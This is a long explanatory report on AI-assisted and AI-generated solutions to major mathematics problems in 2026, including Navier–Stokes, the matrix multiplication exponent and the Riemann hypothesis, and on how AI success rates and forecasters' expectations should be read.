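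People had already found the general strategy. Most specialists were using computers to simulate a likely blow-up and then proving that the numerical errors were small enough not to matter. Luis Martínez-Zoroa took a different approach in his 2021 doctoral dissertation and developed it with his adviser, Diego Córdoba. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they built a solution from an infinite sequence of layers, none of which contains a singularity by itself. Tao (2026) explains that each new layer is a small, localised correction that varies more rapidly in space than earlier ones. The existing flow amplifies the correction exponentially until it dominates, just in time for the next one, with barely any feedback from the correction to the existing flow.

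By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had proved in this way that solutions to a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can blow up. Their proof used an outside force that was smooth for each layer, but the forces for infinitely many layers added up to a rough one, which the Clay version of the problem doesn't allow. The remaining step was to make the combined force smooth.

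OpenAI's effort lasted less than a week. The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September it heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and it set the model to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. Many copies of the model worked in parallel as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. Different groups received different versions of each problem. For example, some tried to prove that fluids stay smooth while others looked for a breakdown.

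Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, proving in about 50 hours that the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force. OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged groups of agents to explore different approaches, and later used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the best insights from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received this help found the proof on 5 September, some 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and check a Lean version. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said the computing cost several million dollars.

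According to OpenAI, people chose the targets, assigned agents to each one and passed ideas between groups of agents, but the ideas came from the agents or from published work. If that is accurate, AI solved Navier–Stokes, though with much more human management than a single prompt.

The Lean check is strong evidence for the theorem, but not necessarily for the written proof that came with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one, according to a summary of their paper in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). If they are right, people who want to understand why the theorem holds can't rely on the Lean check to show that the written proof is correct. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

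### The dispute over priority

OpenAI's effort was prompted by a false rumour that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had solved a Millennium problem. In August they had in fact extended the Córdoba–Martínez-Zoroa method to a smooth force for the Euler equations, using models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Lean had verified the proof by 22 August. They planned to spend some weeks making it readable, but decided to publish just before midnight on 7 September because OpenAI had heard about their progress. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result about 12 hours later.

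Buckmaster's main complaint was about the choice of method. He says that almost nobody else he knew of was trying to solve the Clay problem using a smooth force, and that a model given only the problem statement would be unlikely to find this approach within days. He and Alpöge had entered all their drafts into Codex. He says he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. He also says that the company at first told him the model had been given only the problem statement, and that he learned of the team's larger role only during the conversation. One of OpenAI's proposals was that he alone write a paper presenting its Navier–Stokes result, without Alpöge, who works for a competitor. He declined. Buckmaster stresses that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and is not accusing anyone.

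OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models," Bubeck told reporters, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The company acknowledges that the pair solved the forced Euler problem first. It says it contacted them to propose a joint announcement because the rumour had led it to believe they had also solved Navier–Stokes. It points out that its own Euler result has no outside force and uses a different proof. But it concedes it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

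The similar methods are weak evidence of copying. Statement C, which allows a force, is part of the official problem, and OpenAI gave it to some groups directly. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. This could explain the overlap without a leak of the pair's drafts, though it can't rule out an influence through training data. The rumour's influence is better established, because OpenAI says the rumour inspired the effort. A false report that the problem had been solved contributed to its solution within a week, and a forecast based only on what models can do would have missed that.

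Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official problem description, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Neither took part in the final step. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster published a stronger result, proving that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. This implies statement C, since a force of zero is smooth, and refutes statement A, which OpenAI's proof had left undecided. Tao (2026) reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they first used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales. They then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. Specialists had thought this approach might work, and it resembles the computer-based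 methods that Martínez-Zoroa had avoided.

The pair relied heavily on AI, and the proof has a Lean version. Tao finds the paper technically readable and its strategy broadly clear, but thinks the proof still needs to be written up properly. The pair also worked with Matei Coiculescu on a companion result about the Euler equations without a force, which already has a proof that people can read. OpenAI's agents had settled that question in September.

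### Multiplying large tables of numbers

The next result concerned one of the most common calculations in computing, multiplying two matrices, which are tables of numbers. The method taught in schools takes eight multiplications for two 2-by-2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The saving grows with size, because one can cut a large matrix into four blocks and treat each block like a single number. Each doubling of the size then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight.

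Strassen's discovery raised the question of how far researchers could reduce the number of steps. They express the answer as an exponent of *n*. The ordinary method takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices, and Strassen's takes about *n*^2.81. The exponent can't be lower than 2, because the result has *n*² entries. Decades of work had brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

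An AI-generated proof that OpenAI released on 24 November established that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Doubling the size of very large matrices therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with about 5.2 for the previous best methods and 4 if the exponent had been 2. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) describes two stages. In October, OpenAI published the faster method, which outside researchers have since proved independently. OpenAI's November paper added the lower bound, proving that no method can have a smaller exponent, and Lean has checked the value of the exponent.

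To show that a fast method exists, one only has to present it and count its steps. Proving the lower bound is harder because it requires ruling out every possible faster method, including those nobody has thought of, and for 57 years no one had been able to exclude an exponent of 2. The exponent describes only how the work grows with the size of the matrices, so the new method may not be faster on matrices of everyday size.

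The wording of a forecast can also matter. In 2025, it would have seemed natural to ask when someone would prove that the exponent is 2, but the correct answer turned out to be never.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any given number. Up to one trillion there are 37,607,912,018 primes, and the formula is off by 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this error is always at most roughly the square root of the number one has counted up to. At one trillion, the limit is about 1.1 million.

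Bernhard Riemann stated the Riemann hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes the primes. He suggested that every point where the function equals zero has a real part of 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Each of these zeros adds a kind of wave to the error in estimating how many primes lie below a given number, and the zero's real part determines how quickly the wave grows. If every real part is 1/2, no wave grows much faster than the square root of that number.

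Alpöge and Claude's proof has one hard step and two that specialists understand well, according to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The hard step shows that certain weighted sums over the primes stay below a limit close to the square root, throughout long stretches of numbers. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would eventually push those sums over the limit, so there can't be one. Finally, the zeros are symmetric around 1/2, so none has a smaller real part either.

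The hard step imitates a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov, from his work on a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The task in that version is to show that a curve doesn't have too many points. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each of those points, as (*x* − 3)² has a zero repeated twice at 3. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated *m* times at each of *N* points, then *N* can be at most *D*/*m*, so for a given *D*, a larger *m* gives a tighter limit.

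It was unclear what a repeated zero could mean for ordinary whole numbers. Mathematicians detect a repeated zero of a polynomial by differentiating it, and Alpöge compares the difficulty to differentiating whole numbers. The solution used theta lifts, an established technique for turning one kind of highly symmetric function into another. A chain of lifts can stand in for a repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with proposing that the chain's length be about the square root of the prime sum's length, or roughly 1,000 lifts for a sum up to one million. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) calls this the decisive idea. Alpöge writes that Claude surprised him in this way dozens of times.

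He also describes what he contributed himself. He had the plan of combining two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simplified problem, and he guided the work to the setting where they might apply to the real one. His chronology, which Claude compiled for him, covers six weeks:

- **6 October:** The first entry is a version of Stepanov's argument, which Zvi traces to OpenAI's mass release of that day. Alpöge recognised it as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros.
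- **9 October:** A calculation on a special family of curves followed.
- **19 October:** Alpöge and Claude reworked the known proof for finite number systems so that it depended only on whether certain quantities are positive or negative.
- **20 October:** They switched for good to the weighted prime sum that the final proof uses.
- **16 November:** The chronology ends with the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions. Alpöge says that the proof came together late on the preceding Sunday night.

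The announcement came on 20 November, one day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge wrote that a cynical view of the timing would be wrong.

His account is the main evidence for how the work was divided, but he admits that he doesn't yet understand large parts of the argument and that, where Claude is the expert, he is partly paraphrasing the model's own summaries. One specialist told Quanta Magazine that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean version made it worth taking seriously. Still, the magazine judged that the result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a number theorist writing as Persiflage (2026) considers Alpöge perhaps the most adept at getting new theorems out of AI, but could not tell how much of this was skill and how much was access to better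 models and more computing power. Since Alpöge and Claude both appear to have supplied essential ideas, the proof counts as AI-assisted.

The proof consisted only of about 17 million lines of Lean code, but confirming it took one day. On 21 November the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four checks on university computers, one of which used an independently written checking program, finished the same day without errors.

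There briefly seemed to be a human proof of the same hypothesis too. Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford University, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI. Vakil had planned to wait another year. Torres recounts that about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. According to Zvi, Masullo himself considers it far from ready. Persiflage thought posting it was a mistake, because doing so implied an endorsement and led the press to describe a battle between humans and machines. The draft is unfinished and has known problems, so it doesn't count as a second proof and gives little indication of how soon people would have settled the question on their own.

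### VP versus VNP

The most recently solved of the six problems is also the newest. Leslie Valiant posed it in 1979 as an algebraic counterpart to P versus NP, which was still open on 3 December 2026. Valiant's question was whether some formulas that are easy to write down are unavoidably slow to calculate.

The standard example is the permanent of a square table of numbers. It is the sum of all the products you can form by multiplying one entry from each row, with no two entries from the same column. A 3-by-3 table has only six such products, but a 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 billion billion.

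The determinant uses the same products, except that half of them have a minus sign. This change makes it far easier to calculate. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant the same, so one can turn the entries below the diagonal into zeros and multiply the numbers left on the diagonal. For a 20-by-20 table, that takes a few thousand steps. This method doesn't work for the permanent, because the same subtraction changes its value.

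VP is roughly the class of formulas that have such a shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size. VNP contains VP, and the permanent is among its hardest members. Valiant conjectured that the two classes differ, which would mean that the permanent has no such shortcut.

In December 2026, after a run of AI results in the same field, Quanta Magazine reported two proofs in *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*. A proof must rule out every possible method of calculation, as with the lower bound for matrix multiplication, so no single example could have settled the question.

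### From short counterexamples to long proofs

Author lists don't reliably show how much of each solution came from AI. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI has signed its mathematical papers with only the company's name since the unit distance result, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which holds that credit and responsibility belong to people, not automated systems. The last column of the table is therefore based on what is known about who supplied the ideas. The unforced version of Navier–Stokes has its own row because people and AI divided the work on it differently.

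| Problem | Year posed | Solved | Kind of solution | Degree of AI autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | May 2026 | Counterexample | AI-solved, without step-by-step guidance |
| Jacobian conjecture, three or more dimensions | 1939 | July 2026 | Counterexample | Found with Claude Fable |
| Navier–Stokes, with a smooth force | 1934 | September 2026 | Construction of a singularity | AI-solved, with people directing the agents |
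| Navier–Stokes, without a force | 1934 | November 2026 | Construction of a singularity | AI-assisted |
| Matrix multiplication exponent | 1969 | October to November 2026 | Construction of a method, then proof that none is better | AI-generated |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November 2026 | Proof | AI-assisted, with an expert guide |
| VP versus VNP | 1979 | By December 2026 | Proof | AI involved |

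The order in which AI helped to settle these problems has little to do with how long they had been open, which was 80, 87, 92, 57, 167 and 47 years respectively. The order follows the kind of solution more closely. The first two solutions were counterexamples, and anyone with algebra software can check the Jacobian one. The Navier–Stokes singularity was also an example of something going wrong, but showing that it occurs took a long argument. The three results of late autumn all needed proofs that no exception exists, whether among methods of calculation or among the zeros of the zeta function.

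The counterexamples came first, as one would expect if finding an example is easier for AI than building a long theory. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came only about four months after the Jacobian counterexample. Before 2026, a forecaster could reasonably have expected the theory-building problems to take many years longer.

Six problems are too few to establish a general rule, and the tools were changing at the same time. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes by running thousands of copies of a model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its strongest public model at the time. Later problems may therefore have been harder, or people may have tried them with better systems. An expert who had prepared for the problem since his student days guided the Riemann proof, so it is not evidence that a model could have produced a proof of that length from a single prompt.

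## How many problems does AI attempt for each one it solves?

AI fully solved about one in 17 open problems in the largest set of attempts with a published total. For that set, OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and released the results on 6 October 2026. On a smaller set of harder problems, which a mathematician had chosen beforehand, the best model solved one in 34 at the first attempt. The famous solutions of 2026 don't give a success rate, because the public heard about those attempts only after they succeeded. Forecasting from a success also requires knowing how many other problems the same system tried, what the attempts cost, and how people chose the problems.

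### Ten solutions from 20 attempts or from 2,000

Suppose a company announces that its model has solved ten open problems, trying each problem only once. The announcement would be the same whether the model had tried 20 problems or 2,000, but a 50% success rate would lead to a very different forecast than a 0.5% rate.

| | 20 attempts | 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 0.5% |
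| Range of true rates that fit the result (95% confidence) | 27% to 73% | 0.2% to 0.9% |
| Expected solutions from 50 more attempts at similar problems | 25 | 0.25 |
| Cost per solution, at $300 per attempt | $600 | $60,000 |

In the second case, there is a 78% chance that the next 50 attempts produce nothing.

A model may attempt the same problem many times. If it made 2,000 attempts by trying each of 20 problems 100 times, and solved ten of them, it would have solved half of its problems even though a single attempt rarely worked. The success rate per problem is more useful for judging whether a rich company could solve a particular problem, while the rate per attempt matters more to a mathematician who can afford only one attempt.

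How people choose the problems can matter as much as how many they choose. A team that picks problems for which someone has already suggested a strategy will succeed more often than one that works through a whole catalogue.

For most of the well-known results, outsiders don't know how many problems the AI attempted. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture came from running a model on "a collection of Erdős problems", according to a company statement quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. One success in a collection of ten would suggest a much more capable model than one in 600. Epoch AI notes that the most impressive results have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about the experiments behind them.

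### Neglected Erdős problems

Some of the early AI successes on Erdős problems came from finding solutions in old papers. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The solutions were correct, but GPT-5 had only located them in papers that had been published long before. Weil deleted the post after a backlash.

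In January 2026, a team at Google DeepMind made a more systematic count by running the company's Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's database listed as open. Specialists graded about 200 candidate answers and found 13 that were correct and answered the question Erdős had meant. Eight of those were already in the literature. The other five seemed to be new, or one for every 140 problems tried. The team concluded that the 13 problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

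At the end of October 2025, 685 of the database's problems were open. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI, that number had fallen to 652, but Bloom had also added 112 problems. If Bloom removed none, between 33 problems (if all the additions were already solved) and 145 (if all were open) changed from open to solved in those ten months. At the historical rate for famous conjectures, about three would have changed.

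Even the lower figure is about ten times the historical rate, though it includes human solutions and solutions in old papers that had just been found, as well as AI solutions. It is also a poor guide to famous problems. A problem's age is weak evidence of difficulty if hardly anyone has tried to solve it, so AI can solve many 50-year-old questions without being close to solving one that hundreds of specialists have worked on.

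### Sixty-eight difficult ones

To measure success on problems that people care about, Epoch AI asked Bloom to pick his favourite unsolved Erdős problems, ones he considered both significant and difficult. He picked 68, about a tenth of those still open in August 2026. Five models each got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. They had no internet access but could use algebra software and a stored collection of mathematics papers.

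A problem counted as solved only if the model produced a Lean proof or disproof that passed the checks. Adamczewski and Bloom chose this standard because other ways of checking solutions sometimes accept wrong answers and reject right ones. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none.

Astra's whole run cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, so each solution cost about $10,000 including the failed attempts. A list of successes would show only the $218 and $247 spent on the attempts that worked.

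Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the set-up. This raised the total to five problems out of 68, at a cost of more than $220,000 across all attempts, or about $44,000 per solution. The results of repeated attempts were very uneven:

- Astra solved two problems every time, in ten attempts out of ten.
- It solved a third in two attempts out of four.
- It solved two more in one attempt out of three each.
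- It never solved any of the other 63, in 172 attempts.

The chance of success per attempt therefore varies by problem. Some problems were well within Astra's ability, and a few were at the edge of it, where trying again helped. The 63 unsolved problems are harder to classify. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. So some of the 63 may be solvable with the same model and more money, but if many were that easy, Astra should have solved several of them in 172 attempts.

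The test may understate what the models can do, because each solution also had to be written in Lean. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. A model that found a similar argument would be very unlikely to formalise it for $300.

The choice of problems also lowers the score. Every problem on the list was still open in August 2026, so Bloom had to leave out anything AI had already solved. He estimated that AI had by then solved three to five Erdős problems of similar quality. Adding those to the list would raise AI's score from 7% to between 11% (eight of 71) and 14% (ten of 73).

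### First Proof

First Proof, a public challenge in February 2026, avoided the problem of old papers by using questions whose answers nobody had published. Eleven mathematicians, including a Fields medallist, took ten problems from their own research and gave AI systems a week to solve them, as Harvey (2026) describes in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. The organisers had already proved all ten results and kept the proofs encrypted until the week was over.

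OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model. It first thought that six of the proofs were correct, then reduced this to at least five after specialists commented. This 50% success rate is far higher than one in 34, but the problems were of a different kind. Each already had a proof found by a person, so none was open in the usual sense, and the organisers had picked results with short proofs of about five pages. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI points out that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the organisers solved them. Still, a proof of each certainly existed when the model tried it, whereas a famous conjecture may be false or may need a proof hundreds of pages long.

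The model wasn't fully autonomous either. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that it return to a strategy that had looked promising, and for some problems they submitted the best of several attempts. The model therefore solved five of the ten problems in an unknown number of attempts. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that researchers and amateurs also submitted attempts. If enough teams try the same ten problems, the best score will look better than a typical one.

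Ten problems also give a very imprecise rate. Five successes out of ten fit any true rate from about 19% to 81%.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's fixed list of unsolved problems, also accounts for their importance. An editorial board of mathematicians helps sort them into tiers, from moderately interesting results to breakthroughs, so that ten easy successes don't count the same as ten major ones. The list had grown to 50 problems by the end of July 2026.

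Each problem comes with a verifier, a program written specifically to check proposed solutions to that problem. This works well for problems that ask for a particular object, such as a Hadamard matrix of order 668. Mathematicians conjecture that a Hadamard matrix exists for every order divisible by four, and since 2005 the smallest such order without a known example had been 668. There are 2 to the power 446,224 ways to fill a 668-by-668 grid with +1s and −1s, too many to search. But to check a proposed matrix, a program only has to compare 222,778 pairs of rows and confirm that each pair agrees in exactly 334 places. The matrix that three people and Claude found in August passed this kind of test. Finding it doesn't prove the conjecture, which covers infinitely many orders.

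Problems that need a long theoretical argument are harder to fit into this format, so the list contains many searches for examples. This makes AI's success rate on the list a poor guide to its chances on a problem like P versus NP, where a proof must rule out every possible method.

By mid-September Epoch AI had removed five problems from the list. Two had verifiers that couldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Another asked for a counterexample that might be too large for the verifier to check, in which case every system would have failed. The remaining two were less important than Epoch AI had thought, and an AI had produced a solution to at least one of them, so removing it also removed a success from the record. The success rate therefore depends on whether it is calculated from the original list or the current one.

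The list can show what share of its problems AI has solved, but not how many attempts that took, because anyone can try the problems. Epoch AI's website stopped displaying failed AI attempts in June. OpenAI has bought access to the verifiers, which would let it check many candidate solutions privately.

### OpenAI's release of 6 October

OpenAI's October release, by far the largest source of data, contained 722 manuscripts, which the company sorted into 372 groups, one for each problem. That is why some news reports seem to describe about twice as many results as others. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems in all, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

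AI succeeded on 9.3% of the problems tried if all 372 results count as successes, and on about 5.9% if only full solutions do. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the results, or about 234. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but the drop doesn't mean that the model got worse unless the earlier problems were equally hard.

OpenAI said that a result took, on average, about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive service for individual users. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this would cost between $100 and $1,000. If the failed attempts cost about the same, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000, a range that includes the $10,000 from Epoch AI's test. The failures could easily have cost more, since a model that finds a proof can stop early.

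The average doesn't apply to the most famous result in the release. The model proved that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8, whereas the Riemann hypothesis is that none has a real part above 1/2. Mathematicians had never before ruled out zeros in a strip of fixed width. OpenAI said that this proof didn't come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more computing. The typical cost and success rate may therefore not be much use for a famous problem.

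Surprisingly, the model seems to have done better on important problems than on the rest. Leech and colleagues report that the results cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems. That is a rate of at least 18%, since OpenAI may not have tried all 500. The other 282 results came from at least 3,500 problems, a rate of at most 8%. There are several possible explanations. OpenAI may have spent more computing on famous problems, which also have more special cases worth publishing and more earlier work to build on. The AI ranking may also not match mathematicians' opinions of which problems are important. Still, this is some evidence against the idea that AI solves only questions nobody cares about.

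The results weren't mostly lucky searches for an example either. Only 78 of the 372, or 21%, were counterexamples.

The number of correct solutions is less certain. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, leaving 719, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 of those had a Lean proof of their main results. The widely quoted 42% is therefore the share of manuscripts with such a proof. Of the 372 problems, the share with a Lean proof could be higher or lower, because some problems have several manuscripts. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", in a note quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of part of the release.

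Errors could also spread from one result to another. For example, one paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either of them when Leech and colleagues wrote. If either is wrong, this proof fails too, so the 372 results are not independent evidence for a success rate.

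OpenAI gave the number of problems its model tried, which is more than AI companies usually disclose about their failures but not enough to explain them. Its announcement doesn't explain how the company chose the 4,000 problems or mention a list of the roughly 3,600 on which the model made no progress. Such a list would let forecasters compare success rates by the problems' field, age and fame. Without it, people outside the company can't tell what mix of problems the 5.9% average covers.

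### One long attempt on the zeta function

Anthropic's August result on the zeros of the zeta function shows how much work a single attempt can involve. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. In the first session, Claude came up with and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands and thousands of numerical checks on known zeros and reviewed one another's work. Anthropic says Sumner's part was mostly limited to messages such as "keep going".

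This second session produced a proof that raised the known share of zeros with a real part of exactly 1/2 from 41.6% to 67.2%, though Claude didn't prove the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof combines published methods. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the spacing of the zeros, but they relied on the Riemann hypothesis being true. Several mathematicians had recently found ways to drop that assumption, and Claude joined their work to a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. The proof sets up an expression in which zeros with a real part of 1/2 and zeros elsewhere contribute with different signs, then uses totals that mathematicians know how to calculate to limit how many there can be of each. A simpler case shows how totals can limit a count. If several numbers add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least five of the numbers must be positive, because with four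 or fewer positive numbers the squares would add up to at least 25.

The two sessions used 31 million output tokens (the word fragments a language model writes), more than the 1 to 20 million that Leech and colleagues estimate for an average result in OpenAI's release. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then checked the paper, two outside specialists examined it, and another employee worked with Claude on a Lean proof.

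A forecaster could count this work as one attempt that did not fulfill the original request, one attempt that produced an important result, or one success after at least 650 failed ideas. If Sumner had stopped after the first session, there would have been nothing to publish, and probably nobody outside Anthropic would have heard of the attempt. Success rates therefore depend partly on how long people keep trying, and failures that end early are the most likely to go unrecorded.

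The failure to prove the hypothesis was also a poor predictor of later success. Alpöge and Claude proved it with a different approach three months after Anthropic wrote that it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Problems | Date (2026) | Tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems listed as open, with Gemini | January | 700 | 5 | 0.7% |
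| First Proof, with OpenAI's internal model | February | 10 | At least 5 | At least 50% |
| Difficult Erdős problems, with GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | September | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| The same problems, with repeated attempts | September | 68 | 5 | 7% |
| OpenAI's October release, full solutions only | October | About 4,000 | About 234 | 6% |

The success rates in the table fall sharply after February, even though the models had improved, because the problems were harder and the rules differed. Epoch AI accepted only Lean proofs written on a small budget, while OpenAI counted many results that nobody had fully checked. The similarity between the 7% and 6% rates is probably a coincidence.

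These shares also can't replace a hazard rate, because they measure success per problem tried and a hazard rate measures it per year. Still, at the historical rate of 0.59% a year, mathematicians would need about ten years to solve 6% of a group of famous conjectures, while OpenAI published its results less than six weeks after it began training the model.

Running the same model again would probably not solve another 6%, since the easiest problems have already been solved. Astra's 172 failed attempts suggest how quickly the returns can fall. A better model can then solve a new batch. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of Bloom's 68 problems, while Astra solved two of them on every attempt, so luck is unlikely to explain its lead. The yearly chance that AI solves a given problem therefore depends heavily on how often much better models appear and whether anyone pays to run them on that problem.

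## What did forecasters expect?

Most forecasters expected AI to need years or decades longer than it did. Days before Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the central forecast for it on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, was 2035. A few people came much closer, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who missed the date of the first Millennium solution of 2026 by only a few months. Many of the forecasting questions are still formally open because they require a journal publication or a prize decision as well as a proof.

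### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

Winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was one of the first mathematical milestones for AI that forecasters put dates on. The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students write proofs for six hard problems. The organisers already know the answers, so winning gold is much easier than solving an open problem.

Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists in dangers such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think won gold in July 2025 with 35 of 42 points, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded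 against reality* (2026). The superforecasters had put the chance of gold by then at 2.3%, and the specialists at 8.6%.

The specialists did better on this question, but the two groups were about equally accurate across 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

### A monthly panel on AI

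In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. In the second survey, the institute asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters responded to the survey (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

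The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 20.5%, and the experts' was 20.4%. The experts' median for 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of them gave less than 30% and another quarter gave more than 81%. Mayland, the superforecaster who had said 40% for 2030, said 80% for 2040.

The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy organisations. LEAP had no separate group of mathematicians, so these figures show what people who follow AI expected but give little information about what specialists in the problems thought.

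The forecast of 20% for 2030 was also less pessimistic than it looks. LEAP's rules required recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits two years after publication, so a solution had to be published by the end of 2028 to count by the end of 2030. At the historical hazard rate, the chance that anyone would solve one of the six remaining problems by the end of 2028 was about 11%, a little over half the chance the panel gave to AI.

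OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution more than two years before that deadline. The LEAP question is still open because the Clay Mathematics Institute had not announced a prize decision by 4 December 2026. The institute wrote that the "unhurried nature of the evaluation process remains valuable".

In a later LEAP survey, the thirteenth, which covered a much shorter period, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared six weeks before the end of that year.

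The panel was also too slow on exam-style mathematics. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that a doctoral student might need several days to solve. The median member of the public said 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of the fourth and hardest tier, which the question didn't even cover, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

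### Surveys of AI researchers and complexity theorists

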